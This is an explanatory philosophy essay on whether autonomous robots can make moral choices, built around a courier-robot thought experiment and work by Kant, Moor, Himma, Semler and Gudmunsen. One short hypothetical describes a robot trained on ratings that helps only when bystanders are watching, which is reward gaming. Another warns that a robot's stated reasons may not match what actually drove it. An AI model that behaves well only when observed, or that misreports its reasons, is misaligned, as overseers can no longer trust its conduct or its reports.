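# Can Robots That Choose for Themselves Make Moral Choices?

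## What does the question mean, and what is an autonomous robot?

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. The standard view in philosophy is that adult human beings are moral agents and that animals and machines are not. Robots that work without a person at the controls have led philosophers to reconsider whether machines can be moral agents, in a field called machine ethics or robot ethics. They ask whether a robot could ever make a moral choice, meaning one that we can judge morally as the robot's own, or whether everything a robot does is only an event with good or bad effects.

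Suppose a courier robot is driving across a town with medicine for a patient. It comes upon an injured cyclist, stops to help, and reaches the patient late. Now imagine two versions of this robot that both do this. Version A follows a programmer's rule to stop for anyone lying on the ground. Version B has no such rule. It learned to weigh people's needs, it can say why it stopped, and it would have driven on if the patient had needed the medicine at once.

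### Good effects, moral choices and blame

Effects can be good or bad even if nobody chose them. The robot's stop helped the cyclist and made the patient wait longer, and whether it did more good than harm depends on how badly off each of them was. The answer is the same for both versions of the robot, and it would be the same if the battery had died beside the cyclist and the robot's warning lights had attracted a passing nurse.

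Whether the robot made a moral choice depends on what led it to stop, not on the results. If it did make one, whether it deserves the cyclist's praise or the patient's blame is a separate question. People often make moral choices that turn out badly without deserving blame. For example, a human courier who stopped because the pharmacy had wrongly told her that the medicine could wait made a moral choice, but nobody should blame her for the bad outcome.

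In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Semler (2025) gives an example in which Tommy destroys Marvin's house. The damage is the same whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being, but we need to know which before we can say whether Tommy did wrong or is responsible. Semler also argues that doing wrong and being responsible require different kinds of standing, so an act might count as wrong even if the one who did it is not a fit target of blame. Semler counts eight ideas that philosophers have attached to "moral agency", including having obligations, being answerable to others and acting competently in moral matters. A machine might have that competence and none of the others. The question about robots is interesting mainly when "moral agency" is used in a demanding sense that includes both acting for moral reasons and being responsible.

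"Moral" is ambiguous too, because its opposite can be either "immoral" or "non-moral". This section uses "moral" in the second sense. Lying to the patient about the delay would be immoral, and therefore a moral choice in this sense, because we could judge it as the liar's own. Taking the left of two equally quick streets would be a non-moral choice if it made no moral difference. A philosopher who denies that robots make moral choices means that their behaviour, however much good or harm it does, is no more a moral choice than the wind knocking down Marvin's house, not that robots are wicked.

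A moral agent also differs from a moral patient, which is a being that others can wrong. Semler describes the two as actors and recipients. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) illustrate the difference with a bear in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. A bear that steals food from campers deserves no moral blame, since it is not a moral agent. But a person who tortures the bear for fun wrongs it, because it can feel pain and has interests. Most philosophers hold that every moral agent is also a moral patient, though Semler sees no obvious reason why this must be so. Whether the courier made a moral choice is therefore a separate question from whether a vandal who kicks it wrongs it.

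### What engineers and philosophers mean by autonomy

Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes robots as physical machines that take in the world through sensors and act on it through actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel. This includes self-driving cars, and only a tiny minority of robots are human-shaped. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the international standards body ISO, defines a robot as a programmed mechanism that moves itself or handles things "with a degree of autonomy". It defines autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks without human intervention, based on the machine's own state and what it senses. The phrase "autonomous robot" is therefore nearly redundant, though the degree of autonomy can be very low. Müller notes that typical industrial robots follow a complete script with hardly any sensing and no learning.

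Machine autonomy means working without real-time human input. This is by far the most common meaning of "autonomy" among people who study robots. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 research papers that used the word. Only 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those used the word to mean how far the robot runs without a human operator. Another 238 papers used "autonomous" only as a label. Just 34 used the word to refer to the robot's cognitive abilities.

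Machine autonomy comes in degrees. In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, Formosa (2021) ties the degree to the range of inputs a machine can respond to and the range of conditions in which it can operate by itself. Engineers also sort machines by the human's role in the decision. If the courier had to wait for a dispatcher's order before stopping, the human would be "in the loop". If it stopped by itself unless a dispatcher told it otherwise, the human would be "on the loop". In both versions of the story, no dispatcher can step in, so the human is "out of the loop".

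In philosophy, by contrast, personal autonomy means governing oneself by values that are one's own and that one can examine and revise. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), cite the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition of it as a second-order capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and then either identify with them or change them in the light of one's higher values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) divides the conditions that theorists propose for autonomy into two families. Competency conditions require capacities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions require that a person's desires and values be her own, usually in the sense that she could reflect on them and endorse them. A person can have autonomy in general and lack it on one point. For example,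 an addicted smoker may govern the rest of his life well but be unable to control his smoking.

Kant's autonomy is narrower and stricter: it is the capacity to give oneself the moral law. Schaab's *Kant on Autonomy of the Will* reconstructs how Kant arrives at this idea. Kant starts from duty, which binds us whatever we want. A man who helps others because their suffering pains him does what duty requires, but only as long as his feelings move him to do it, and Kant denies that his act has true moral worth. To act *from* duty, and not merely in conformity with it, a person must choose by something other than inclination or a hoped-for result. That leaves the form of the principle she acts on, which she tests by asking whether she could also will that it become a law for everyone. This test is Kant's categorical imperative, and a will that can govern itself by it is, in his phrase, "a law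 to itself".

Schaab explains that Kant distinguishes between who makes a law binding and who decides its content. Kant seems to hold that the content of the moral law comes from reason alone and is not up to anyone, so autonomy in his sense does not let people live by any law they like. Personal autonomy has no such restriction. A woman who decides after long thought to devote her life to chess exercises personal autonomy, though no moral obligation is involved.

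A self-driving car has machine autonomy but not the other two kinds. Formosa and colleagues compare it with a remote-controlled car, which cannot move unless somebody works the controls. The self-driving car finds its own route and adjusts to traffic. But it does not evaluate whether taking a passenger to the airport is worthwhile, cannot reject that goal, and does not test whether its braking policy could be a law for all drivers. Some engineers dislike the word "autonomous" for this reason. Nicols, who contributed to the engineering society SAE's standard on driving automation, told Mobility Engineering Technology that the term is misleading because it suggests "almost like a self-governance", whereas the systems are automated.

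Version B of the courier is harder to classify than the car. It weighs people's needs, which seems like more than steering. But a robot could weigh needs by values it has learned without being able to examine and change those values, and it is unclear from the story whether version B can do that.

### The standard account of moral agency

Formosa and colleagues treat as standard the account of moral agency in Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009). Himma presents it as what philosophers generally think. On this account, an agent performs acts, which are things it does intentionally. People and dogs are agents, but a tree is not, because it doesn't grow its leaves intentionally. To be a moral agent, a robot would also have to be accountable, meaning that moral standards would apply to its behaviour and others would be entitled to hold it to them.

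On this account, a moral agent needs only two capacities. One is the capacity to choose its acts freely. Himma writes that the agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry, B has not freely chosen what he does in his rage. But the rage is in B, and he acts on it with his own muscles, so being a direct cause must mean more than that the movement started inside the body. Theories of free will differ on how much more. Formosa and colleagues restate this capacity as one for rational deliberation, which shifts the emphasis from causing an act to thinking it through.

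The other capacity is knowledge of right and wrong. Himma's reason for including it is familiar from the law: we do not punish people whose psychosis prevents them from understanding the moral character of what they do. He breaks the knowledge down into four abilities:

- understanding moral concepts such as good, wrong, obligatory and permissible, at least to a minimal degree;
- grasping basic moral principles, for instance that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it;
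- picking out the facts that bring a principle into play, as when one sees that pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger falls under the rule against harm;
- applying the principle correctly in clear cases, so that one can tell that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

These requirements are easy for a human adult to meet. They do not include good judgment in hard cases, or even good behaviour, since a murderer can have all four abilities. Version A of the courier does poorly on them. Its rule mentions people lying on the ground, so it would stop for a sunbather. It detects posture, but the morally important fact that someone is hurt and needs help plays no part in what it does. Version B responds to needs and would have acted differently if the needs had been different, which is at least the outward sign of the last two abilities on the list.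 Whether it understands the concept of wrong is a separate question. Himma thinks that both capacities presuppose consciousness.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The standard account sorts beings into moral agents and everything else, but the philosopher James Moor proposed a finer scale for machines. The weakest category he describes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) is the *ethical impact agent*, a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the demand for child jockeys.

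*Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into their design. Moor's examples are a device that warns a pilot of the ground or another plane, and a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. *Explicit ethical agents* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. Moor's model is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three general laws before they act. He thinks of such machines as acting from ethics and not merely according to it, which echoes Kant's distinction between acting from duty and acting in conformity with it. *Full ethical agents*, such as normal adult humans, also make ethical judgments, but they have consciousness, intentionality (beliefs and desires about things) and free will as well.

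Formosa and colleagues use a toaster to illustrate the scale. A toaster that burns your hand has an ethical impact. A toaster with a warning light has an ethical consideration built into its design. An explicit ethical toaster would switch on the light because it had deliberated about its obligation to warn people. They say the first two are not moral agents in any interesting sense, and the third is still very limited because it can only make toast and work a light.

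Both versions of the courier are ethical impact agents, because their stopping affected the cyclist and the patient. Version A is also an implicit ethical agent, because someone wrote its rule with injured people in mind and the robot reacts automatically to one fixed kind of situation. Asimov's robots have written laws too, but those laws are general and the robots must work out what they require in each new case, so a written rule alone does not make a robot an implicit agent. Version B fits the description of an explicit ethical agent, because it takes in morally relevant facts, settles a conflict between two people's needs and can justify the result.

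How much that classification implies about version B depends on which of Moor's texts one reads. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the 2009 essay, Moor (2007) wrote that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least" acts as if it had them, and that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. The 2009 essay omits both remarks. On the earlier wording, version B qualifies as an explicit agent by its behaviour alone, and a long enough list of rules might bring version A closer to being one.

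Moor advised builders of robots to aim for explicit ethical agents and thought full ones unlikely in the foreseeable future, if they were possible at all. But he uses "ethical agent" broadly. Semler points out that only full ethical agents seem to match what philosophers mean by a moral agent, so a watch's place on Moor's scale doesn't make it even a limited moral agent. The hard case is version B, which does what an explicit ethical agent does and may or may not have what a full one has.

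### Where a robot might fall short

A robot with no beliefs, desires or intentions would fail the standard account before morality is even considered, because it would not be an agent. Its stopping would be more like a tree growing leaves than like anything a dog does. If the robot is an agent, its program may still leave no room for free choice, or its designers may have shaped its values so thoroughly that the choice is theirs. It may produce the right moral words without understanding them. It may have no experiences, which on Himma's view would be enough to rule it out. Some people would exclude it simply because it is not human.

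Hakli and Mäkelä collect the capacities that various writers have thought necessary for moral agency, and their list is longer than Himma's. Besides intentionality, rational action, autonomy and normative understanding, it includes emotions, empathy and social capacities such as reciprocity. They do not claim that every item is necessary. They also notice that philosophers tend to pick a capacity, argue that responsibility requires it and show that robots lack it, and that roboticists then answer that they will build it into the next generation. That answer may be fair for memory, planning or even self-reflection, but it does not address an objection to the robot's origin, because the next generation will also have been designed.

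## What makes a choice a moral choice?

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer, even a child, the same fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. His pricing conforms to morality but isn't motivated by it, since he isn't trying to be fair to the child. If he could profitably cheat children in secret, he would no longer have this reason to treat them fairly. As Arpaly (2002) puts it in *Moral Worth*, we are happy that such a shopkeeper does the right thing but feel that it is "a mere accident", and we don't give him moral credit for it.

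Philosophers say that the shopkeeper's act lacks moral worth. An act has moral worth if the person who did it deserves credit for doing right. Moral worth is a narrower idea than moral choice. The shopkeeper is a normal adult who could have set his prices out of concern for the child, so we can judge his pricing as his own and think him rather cold. He has the ability to act for moral reasons, meaning considerations that count morally for or against an act, even when he doesn't use it. A cash register that charges everyone the same price lacks this ability, so it doesn't make even a cold or selfish choice. We need to know whether a robot has the ability, and acts with moral worth help by showing what it looks like in use.

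### Doing right while believing it is wrong

On Arpaly's account, a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if she does it for the relevant moral reasons, that is, "in response to the features that make ..." (quoted in lecture notes from MIT, 2009). She does not have to think of those features as moral. Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, gives Arpaly's example of Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel, who believes that he ought to hand Jim, a man escaping from slavery, over to the authorities. When the chance comes, Huck can't do it. According to Arpaly, this is because he has spent a long time with Jim and has come to see him as a person like himself. The fact that Jim is a person is also what makes it right to protect him, so Huck acts for the right reason even though he thinks he is doing wrong.

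Not everyone accepts this. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe two camps. Arpaly's camp says a morally worthy act is one the agent performs because of the features that make it right. The other camp says the agent must perform it because it is right. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, belongs to the second camp and requires that the agent care about doing what is right and know that the act is right. This seems to exclude Huck, who doesn't believe he is acting rightly, though Sliwa argues that the condition gives an attractive account of people with false moral convictions like his.

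The disagreement matters for version B of the courier. If Arpaly is right, the robot could act for a moral reason simply by responding to the cyclist's need. If Sliwa is right, it would have to know that stopping was right and care about that, and we can't tell from the story whether it does. I think Huck's case only partly favours Arpaly.

Huck worries about right and wrong throughout the episode, so he has moral concepts, but he misapplies them. His case shows that someone can act for a moral reason without recognising that reason as moral, but not that a being with no moral concepts could do the same.

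### Noticing, weighing and adjusting

Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. We can test the courier for each by changing one detail of the story and asking what the robot would do.

An agent must be able to notice the morally relevant features of a situation as morally relevant. For Semler, it doesn't matter whether people see or hear that someone is in pain, work it out from a description, or learn it from somebody else. Suppose the cyclist is sitting against a wall with a broken wrist. Version A drives past, because nobody is lying on the ground. Version B should stop if it really detects need, even if it can't see the cyclist and only hears from a passer-by that someone is hurt around the corner. An agent might also fail to notice need simply because its perception is poor. Semler imagines a person who knows that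 causing pain counts against an act but has trouble reading faces, and a robot with a poor camera could be in the same position.

An agent must also treat what it notices as a reason. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower one and injure nobody. He might notice that the injury is morally significant and still not count it against the quick path. Likewise, a robot could label the cyclist "injured", log the label for the insurers, and ignore it when planning its route. Version A's programmer presumably thought that people on the ground often need help, and so treated need as a reason, but the robot itself does not weigh any reasons. Version B weighs the cyclist's need against the patient's. That seems to be enough for Semler, who says that an agent recognises a reason if the information features as a reason when the agent evaluates its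 possible actions.

Semler adds that having moral concepts probably requires at least the ability to tell moral norms from conventional ones. This suggests another test. Suppose the delivery company tells its robots to ring the doorbell twice and never to leave an injured person in the road, then cancels both instructions. Version B should stop ringing twice but keep helping injured people. If it drops both habits equally readily, it was probably just following company policy.

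Finally, an agent must be able to change its decision when the reasons change. Semler calls this regulative control, and gives the example of a person dividing money between two others, who would divide it differently if she learned that one had stolen from the other. Version A lacks this control. It would stop even if the patient had ten minutes to live, or if three paramedics were already treating the cyclist. Version B would drive on for the dying patient. It should also drive on if paramedics were already there, but it should not change its decision because the cyclist is wearing a different jersey.

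The same method can expose a robot that resembles Kant's shopkeeper. A courier trained with rewards for high ratings from bystanders might do everything version B does on a busy street, but leave the cyclist where she was on an empty road at night. Engineers can test a robot in thousands of such variations, which nobody can do with a shopkeeper.

Still, the variations are only evidence of what moved the agent. A human courier who stops out of concern tonight might drive past tomorrow after a sixteen-hour shift, but that would not mean she lacked concern tonight. Some philosophers also hold that an agent must feel moved by a moral reason, which is part of the dispute about consciousness. Semler argues in the thesis that present machines have only a minimal level of moral competence.

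### Understanding why an act is right

An agent might respond to moral reasons without understanding them. Semler imagines someone who recognises moral reasons, gives them weight and acts accordingly, perhaps by following a moral rulebook, but has no idea how the reasons support the conclusions. To say what is missing, Semler uses an account by the philosopher Alison Hills, on which understanding why something is so consists of six abilities. Take the claim that the courier was right to stop, and suppose that the explanation is that the cyclist was hurt and the patient could wait. Someone who understands why stopping was right can do the following:

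1. follow another person's explanation of why it was right;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the cyclist's injury and the patient's ability to wait that stopping was right, or probably right;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, for instance one with a pedestrian who has twisted an ankle and a parcel of books;
5. give the correct explanation on hearing that stopping was right;
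6. give the correct explanation in the similar case on hearing the verdict there.

Version A has none of these abilities. Its makers could add a recording that says "I stopped because you needed help", but the robot would also play it to a sunbather who didn't need help. Version B can say why it stopped, which is evidence of the fifth ability and perhaps of the second. The story doesn't show whether it has the others. To test for them, someone would have to offer the robot good and bad explanations and ask it about new cases.

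Version B's explanation may also be untrue. One component of a robot might do the steering while another composes plausible sentences about it, with no information about what the steering component did. People, too, sometimes give reasons that were not their own. One way to check the explanation is to test whether it predicts behaviour. If version B says it stopped because the medicine could wait, making the medicine urgent should make it drive on.

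Some philosophers ask for more than Hills does. Wallach and Vallor want moral agents to understand "the fabric of moral life" in a holistic and richly embodied way. Semler quotes them and replies that most humans may not meet that standard. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa thinks that Hills's list is too narrow. Sliwa takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, and thinks an account based on giving and following explanations can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much for acquiring that ability.

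Huck is a problem for a strict use of the list. He would fail badly if asked to explain why he was right to protect Jim, yet it would be odd to conclude that he made no moral choice. A more plausible requirement is that a moral agent have Hills's abilities in a fair range of cases, though not in every case in which it acts. By that standard, a single explanation from version B, good or bad, would not show whether it understood morality.

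### The argument that rules cannot capture morality

Version A does badly on all these tests because its one rule is crude. Its programmer could try to improve the rule by adding exceptions. The robot could stop for anyone lying on the ground unless they are sunbathing or paramedics are already treating them. The programmer could add another exception for urgent medicine, and an exception to that one for cyclists who are bleeding heavily. But each addition deals with one case and leaves others, and deciding what counts as urgent medicine or heavy bleeding takes judgment.

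Some philosophers think that no such list could be complete. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy holds that moral judgment responds to the particulars of each case and does not depend on general principles, a view called moral particularism. Others accept moral principles but think that people need a faculty of judgment to use them.

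Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this idea in a 2015 argument against autonomous weapons. Danaher's *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) reconstructs the argument in two premises. The first is that a machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it. The second is that moral judgment is not codifiable. From these premises, it follows that no machine can exercise moral judgment.

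Purves, Jenkins and Strawser spend little time on the first premise, because they think it fairly obvious that robots run on step-by-step instructions. They also leave open what moral judgment requires instead of rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's intuitions about cases until they fit together. They think a computer can have none of these, and they cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of discrete instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. They admit they could be wrong about morality or machines. If they are right, the conclusion holds for every future machine, not just the weapons of 2015.

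Danaher objects to the first premise because, with machine learning, programmers do not have to write down any moral principles. They give the machine rules for statistical induction, and it derives its own principles from a large set of sample cases. Another possible route is to emulate a human brain on a computer. Semler similarly replies that codifiability, if it is the problem, concerns how people program machines, and that an artificial agent might deliberate much as humans do without following a moral rulebook.

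This reply seems right as far as it goes. Version B's software still consists of instructions, but they tell the computer to multiply and add numbers, and none of them is about cyclists. McDowell and Dancy deny that principles of conduct can replace moral judgment, which is not a claim about arithmetic. A defender of the argument could claim that no procedure, including arithmetic, could produce sound moral judgment, but the failure of moral codes does not establish this much stronger claim. The machine would also not need perfect judgment to be a moral agent, since people who often judge badly are still moral agents.

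But a robot can work without a rulebook and still not respond to moral reasons. Suppose that nearly everyone who needed help in version B's training cases was lying down. The robot might then have learned to respond to posture, and would be following version A's rule in a form that nobody can read. Its makers could find out only by testing it on cases where people lying down don't need help or people standing up do.

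### Good decisions without the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument does not depend on codifiability. They concede that a machine might make fewer factual mistakes than a soldier, such as taking a civilian for a combatant, and fewer practical ones, such as firing too late. In Danaher's illustration of this concession, a soldier with sound moral judgment picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time and a machine with no moral judgment does so only 5% of the time, which makes it hard to insist on sending the soldier.

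Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that the machine would still not be acting for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but doesn't care about other people's suffering. Many of us would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, even if they never hit the wrong target. The three philosophers treat this as a serious moral objection to autonomous weapons, but they accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

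*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) rejects the argument as unsound. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (Young, 2022) defends deploying some autonomous weapons on the grounds that human soldiers don't necessarily act in an ideal way either. That is a reasonable point about which weapons to use, but it doesn't show that machines make moral choices as soldiers do. A soldier who kills a legitimate target out of hatred still makes a moral choice, though a bad one. If Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are right, the machine does not act for any reason, good or bad. They think that acting for a reason requires attitudes such as beliefs and desires, or at least taking some consideration to count in favour of the act, and that machines have no such attitudes. Because this is a claim about minds, showing that a machine learns from examples or makes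 fewer mistakes is not enough to refute it.

### A machine that copies human decisions

In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) tries to show that a machine could respond to moral reasons even if nobody can codify morality. Gudmunsen imagines a "Moral Decision Machine", whose designers have assembled a huge database of human moral decisions from hundreds of years. Each entry, or snapshot, records the facts of a situation and what a person did in it. The machine gathers the same kinds of facts about its own situation, searches for a snapshot that matches it in all relevant respects, and does what the human did. When the situation changes, it searches again. In a hostage crisis, for example, it would negotiate, give instructions and explain itself as a human negotiator once did in a very similar crisis.

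Gudmunsen accepts that the machine would sometimes behave oddly. It might copy a patient negotiator until the hostage-taker refused to surrender, then find a new snapshot and copy an aggressive negotiator who wanted to storm the building. It would also repeat human blunders, but people blunder too, and we still think they respond to moral reasons. Gudmunsen answers the objection that the machine isn't using its own judgment by saying that a person who uses a calculator still acts for herself. Gudmunsen also considers the database, which is inside the machine, as much the machine's own as a brain is a human's.

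The codifiability problem may still apply to the machine, however. No two situations are exactly alike, so it must ignore some differences and not others. The courier would have to treat a patient waiting for insulin differently from one waiting for hay fever tablets, while ignoring the colour of the cyclist's jersey. Gudmunsen says that the designers would have to calibrate the margin of error until most people agreed that it accounted for all the morally relevant differences. But knowing which differences are morally relevant is a large part of moral judgment. If the designers can write that knowledge into the search, they have codified much of what particularists consider uncodifiable. If they can't, the machine will often copy the wrong case.

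It is also doubtful that the machine acts for the human's reasons. Gudmunsen argues that moral reasons depend on the facts of a situation, so two situations with the same relevant facts contain the same moral reasons. Even if so, it doesn't follow that anyone responded to those reasons. Suppose the machine runs a shop, and the closest snapshot is of Kant's shopkeeper serving a child. The machine will charge the fair price, as the shopkeeper did, but neither does so for the child's sake. On Semler's analysis, the machine changes its behaviour when the facts change, but nothing in the story suggests that it counts any fact for or against an action.

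### Deferring to an adviser or a module

Gudmunsen stops short of calling the Moral Decision Machine a moral agent because it defers to others on moral questions. In Hills's example of such deference, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend and accepts the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Many philosophers see a problem with this, although they would see none if Eleanor took her friend's word for the time of a train. They usually do not object to children learning morality from adults, or to adults taking advice and thinking it over.

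Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with Eleanor's way of settling the question. Hills thinks that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Gudmunsen illustrates this with someone who accepts on trust that eating meat is wrong but fails to conclude that eating chicken is wrong. In a passage that Altepeter quotes in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Hills contrasts a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", with someone who merely has access to one. Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen think the problem is that a belief Eleanor takes from her friend doesn't express her own character. Sarah McGrath points out that people with superior moral judgment are hard to identify. In the survey *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills also considers the more radical possibilities that there is no moral knowledge, or that people can't pass it on by testimony.

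This problem can be overstated. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, grants that testimony gives us at best knowledge, not understanding. But relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and we would not necessarily understand more if we ignored it. If Eleanor ignored her reliable friend and kept eating meat without thinking about it, she would understand no more than before.

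Gudmunsen thinks that the Moral Decision Machine has a good excuse for deferring, since it is "morally blind" and has as much reason to rely on humans as a blind person has to rely on directions. Gudmunsen also says that the machine has moral understanding, because it responds adequately to moral reasons. But Semler's follower of a rulebook shows that it is possible to respond to moral reasons without understanding them, and Gudmunsen admits earlier in the chapter that the machine might not understand the reasons it responds to. The objection Gudmunsen takes seriously is about personal autonomy. The machine's actions do not come from its own values, so if deference undermines autonomy, the machine is neither autonomous nor responsible.

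A machine that copies people will copy their mistakes. Suppose instead that the robot courier contains a sealed module that always gives the morally correct answer, and the rest of the robot always acts on that answer. A human courier might similarly phone a wise adviser whenever she faces a moral problem and always follow the advice. Both will reliably do the right thing.

The human courier is arguably acting for moral reasons. On Sliwa's account, she may deserve full credit, because she wants to do right and knows from a reliable source what is right. A Kantian might give her less credit. Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, notes that if morality requires us to act from duty, doing something simply because someone told us to is not enough. On Arpaly's account, it would matter whether she is moved at all by the cyclist's need or only by the adviser's word.

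Whichever account is correct, the human courier's decision to telephone is itself a moral choice. She picked this adviser, she can ask for reasons, and she can hang up if the adviser tells her to run the cyclist over. The rest of the robot can do none of this. If someone replaced the module with one that always selected the cruellest action, the robot would carry out its instructions in the same way.

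A defender of the robot could object that this comparison treats the module as separate from the robot. A person does not defer to her own brain, and if the module is part of the robot in the same way, the robot is not deferring to anything. The objection seems fair, but it makes the module's inner workings crucial. If the module notices people's needs, weighs them and adjusts its answers when they change, then the robot responds to moral reasons much as version B does. If the module is an enormous table of answers, the people who compiled the table did the noticing and weighing. In either case, we cannot tell from the correctness of the answers whether the robot acts for moral reasons.

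Gudmunsen suggests that many learning systems may also defer, including those that learn from human feedback or from records of what people have said and done. If version B learned this way, it too might be deferring to its teachers. But children also learn from correction and example, and they do not go on deferring on every moral question as adults. Boyd argues that testimony can even be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative and not merely deferential. Version B would have a better claim to its moral views if it could apply what it had learned to cases its teachers never considered, and could sometimes give a good reason for thinking they had judged a case wrongly.

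## Does the one who chooses have to be human?

Some people would say that the courier robot cannot make a moral choice because it isn't human. They could mean that nothing outside our species could ever make one, whatever it was like. Or they could mean that moral choices require certain abilities, such as weighing reasons and understanding why lying is wrong, and that only humans have had those abilities so far. In that case, a robot that acquired them could make moral choices.

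Every uncontroversial example of a moral agent is human, but that doesn't show that a moral agent has to be human. Only humans played chess for most of its history, yet nothing in the game requires a human player.

### A nurse from another planet

Suppose a nurse called Mara has worked in a small town for thirty years. She sits up with dying patients who have no family. She once gave a man the wrong dose, reported herself before anyone noticed, and apologised to him. A drug company offered her money to recommend its product. She needed the money, so she thought about it overnight, but she refused because her patients trusted her advice. After her death, a pathologist finds that her organs are unlike those of any animal on Earth, because she came from another planet.

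The townspeople would have no reason to take back their praise. Mara refused the money for the same reason a good human nurse would have, and the shape of her liver has no bearing on that reason. The discovery also wouldn't excuse her if she had taken the bribe. So being human doesn't seem to matter in itself.

Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* uses E.T., the stranded alien from the film, in a similar way. E.T. feels homesick and has more compassion for other species than most humans do, which makes it hard to insist that only humans have rights. Mara's case extends this argument from moral patients to moral agents.

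The case can't show that any real alien or robot could reason and act as a good person does, because it stipulates that Mara does. We may also accept her so readily because she is human in everything but biology. She gets tired, needs money and grows fond of her patients. Someone who suspects this has given up the claim that a moral agent must be biologically human, but can still claim that it must live something like a human life.

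### Kant on rational beings

Kant did not think a moral agent had to be human. He writes at the start of *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that the command not to lie holds "not merely for human beings" but for other rational beings too. He argues that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity, whereas human nature, which we learn about from experience, might have been different. If lying were wrong only because humans happen to dislike being deceived, the ban on it would be what Kant calls a practical rule, not a moral law. He concludes that the basis of obligation lies in reason alone, though experience sharpens the judgment people need to see where a law applies.

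Herrero Olivera (2021) traces Kant's interest in rational beings on other planets through three of his works, and argues that these beings gave him the perspective he needed to ask what a human being is. Kant also allowed for wills unlike ours. In the passage reprinted as *On Moral Principles*, he describes obligation as the relation of moral laws to a will that does not by nature always follow them. Humans have impulses that conflict with reason, so for them the moral law is a command. A being whose will always agreed with reason would act on the same law without being commanded. For Kant, then, a robot's lack of temptations would not disqualify it, but it would still need a will, which a simple machine like a cash register does not have.

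Kant's view thus allows for non-human moral agents, but it isn't easy to qualify as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, his attempt to prove that morality really binds us rests on the position that creatures with rational wills possess autonomy. The question for version B of the courier would be whether it has a rational will, and weighing one person's needs against another's doesn't settle that.

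Kant never explained how we could recognise a non-human person. Hamblin-Yule (2023), in *The Gallows Alien*, proposes a test based on one of Kant's examples. A man claims that he can't resist his lust, but admits that he would if a gallows stood ready to hang him straight afterwards. Then his prince orders him, on pain of the same death, to give false evidence against an honourable man. He may not know whether he would refuse, but he knows that he could, and Kant thinks this shows him his freedom. Animals are also capable of the first kind of restraint. A mouse will leave cheese alone if a cat is sitting beside it, and Hamblin-Yule's dog sometimes refrains from barking at the mailman to get a treat. Only refusing the prince sets duty against everything the man wants. Hamblin-Yule concludes that we may count a non-human species as persons once we have seen at least one member give up its life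 for the sake of duty.

This is a severe test, and Mara never passed it. It also works poorly for robots. Hamblin-Yule designed it for living organisms, which normally struggle to stay alive. A bomb-disposal robot that rolls onto a mine gives up nothing it was trying to keep, and a programmer could add a self-destruct rule to version A in an afternoon. One alien's result can count for the rest only because members of a species share their basic capacities, whereas two couriers from the same factory can run entirely different software, as versions A and B do.

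### Needs, upbringing and community

The best case for tying morality to human life starts from the fact that people get hurt, fall ill, grow old and depend on each other. Promises matter to them because they make plans that others can ruin. David Hume argued in 1751 that if nature had given everyone all they wanted, nobody would have thought of justice. A being that nothing could harm or disappoint might register that the cyclist's leg is broken, just as it registers that the road is wet, without knowing why a broken leg is bad.

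People do respond to needs they don't share. A man can be a good midwife. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still treat someone else's pain as a reason to help. But these people still know what it is to be thirsty, frightened or lonely. The examples show that a moral agent doesn't have to share every need it responds to, but not that it could have no needs at all.

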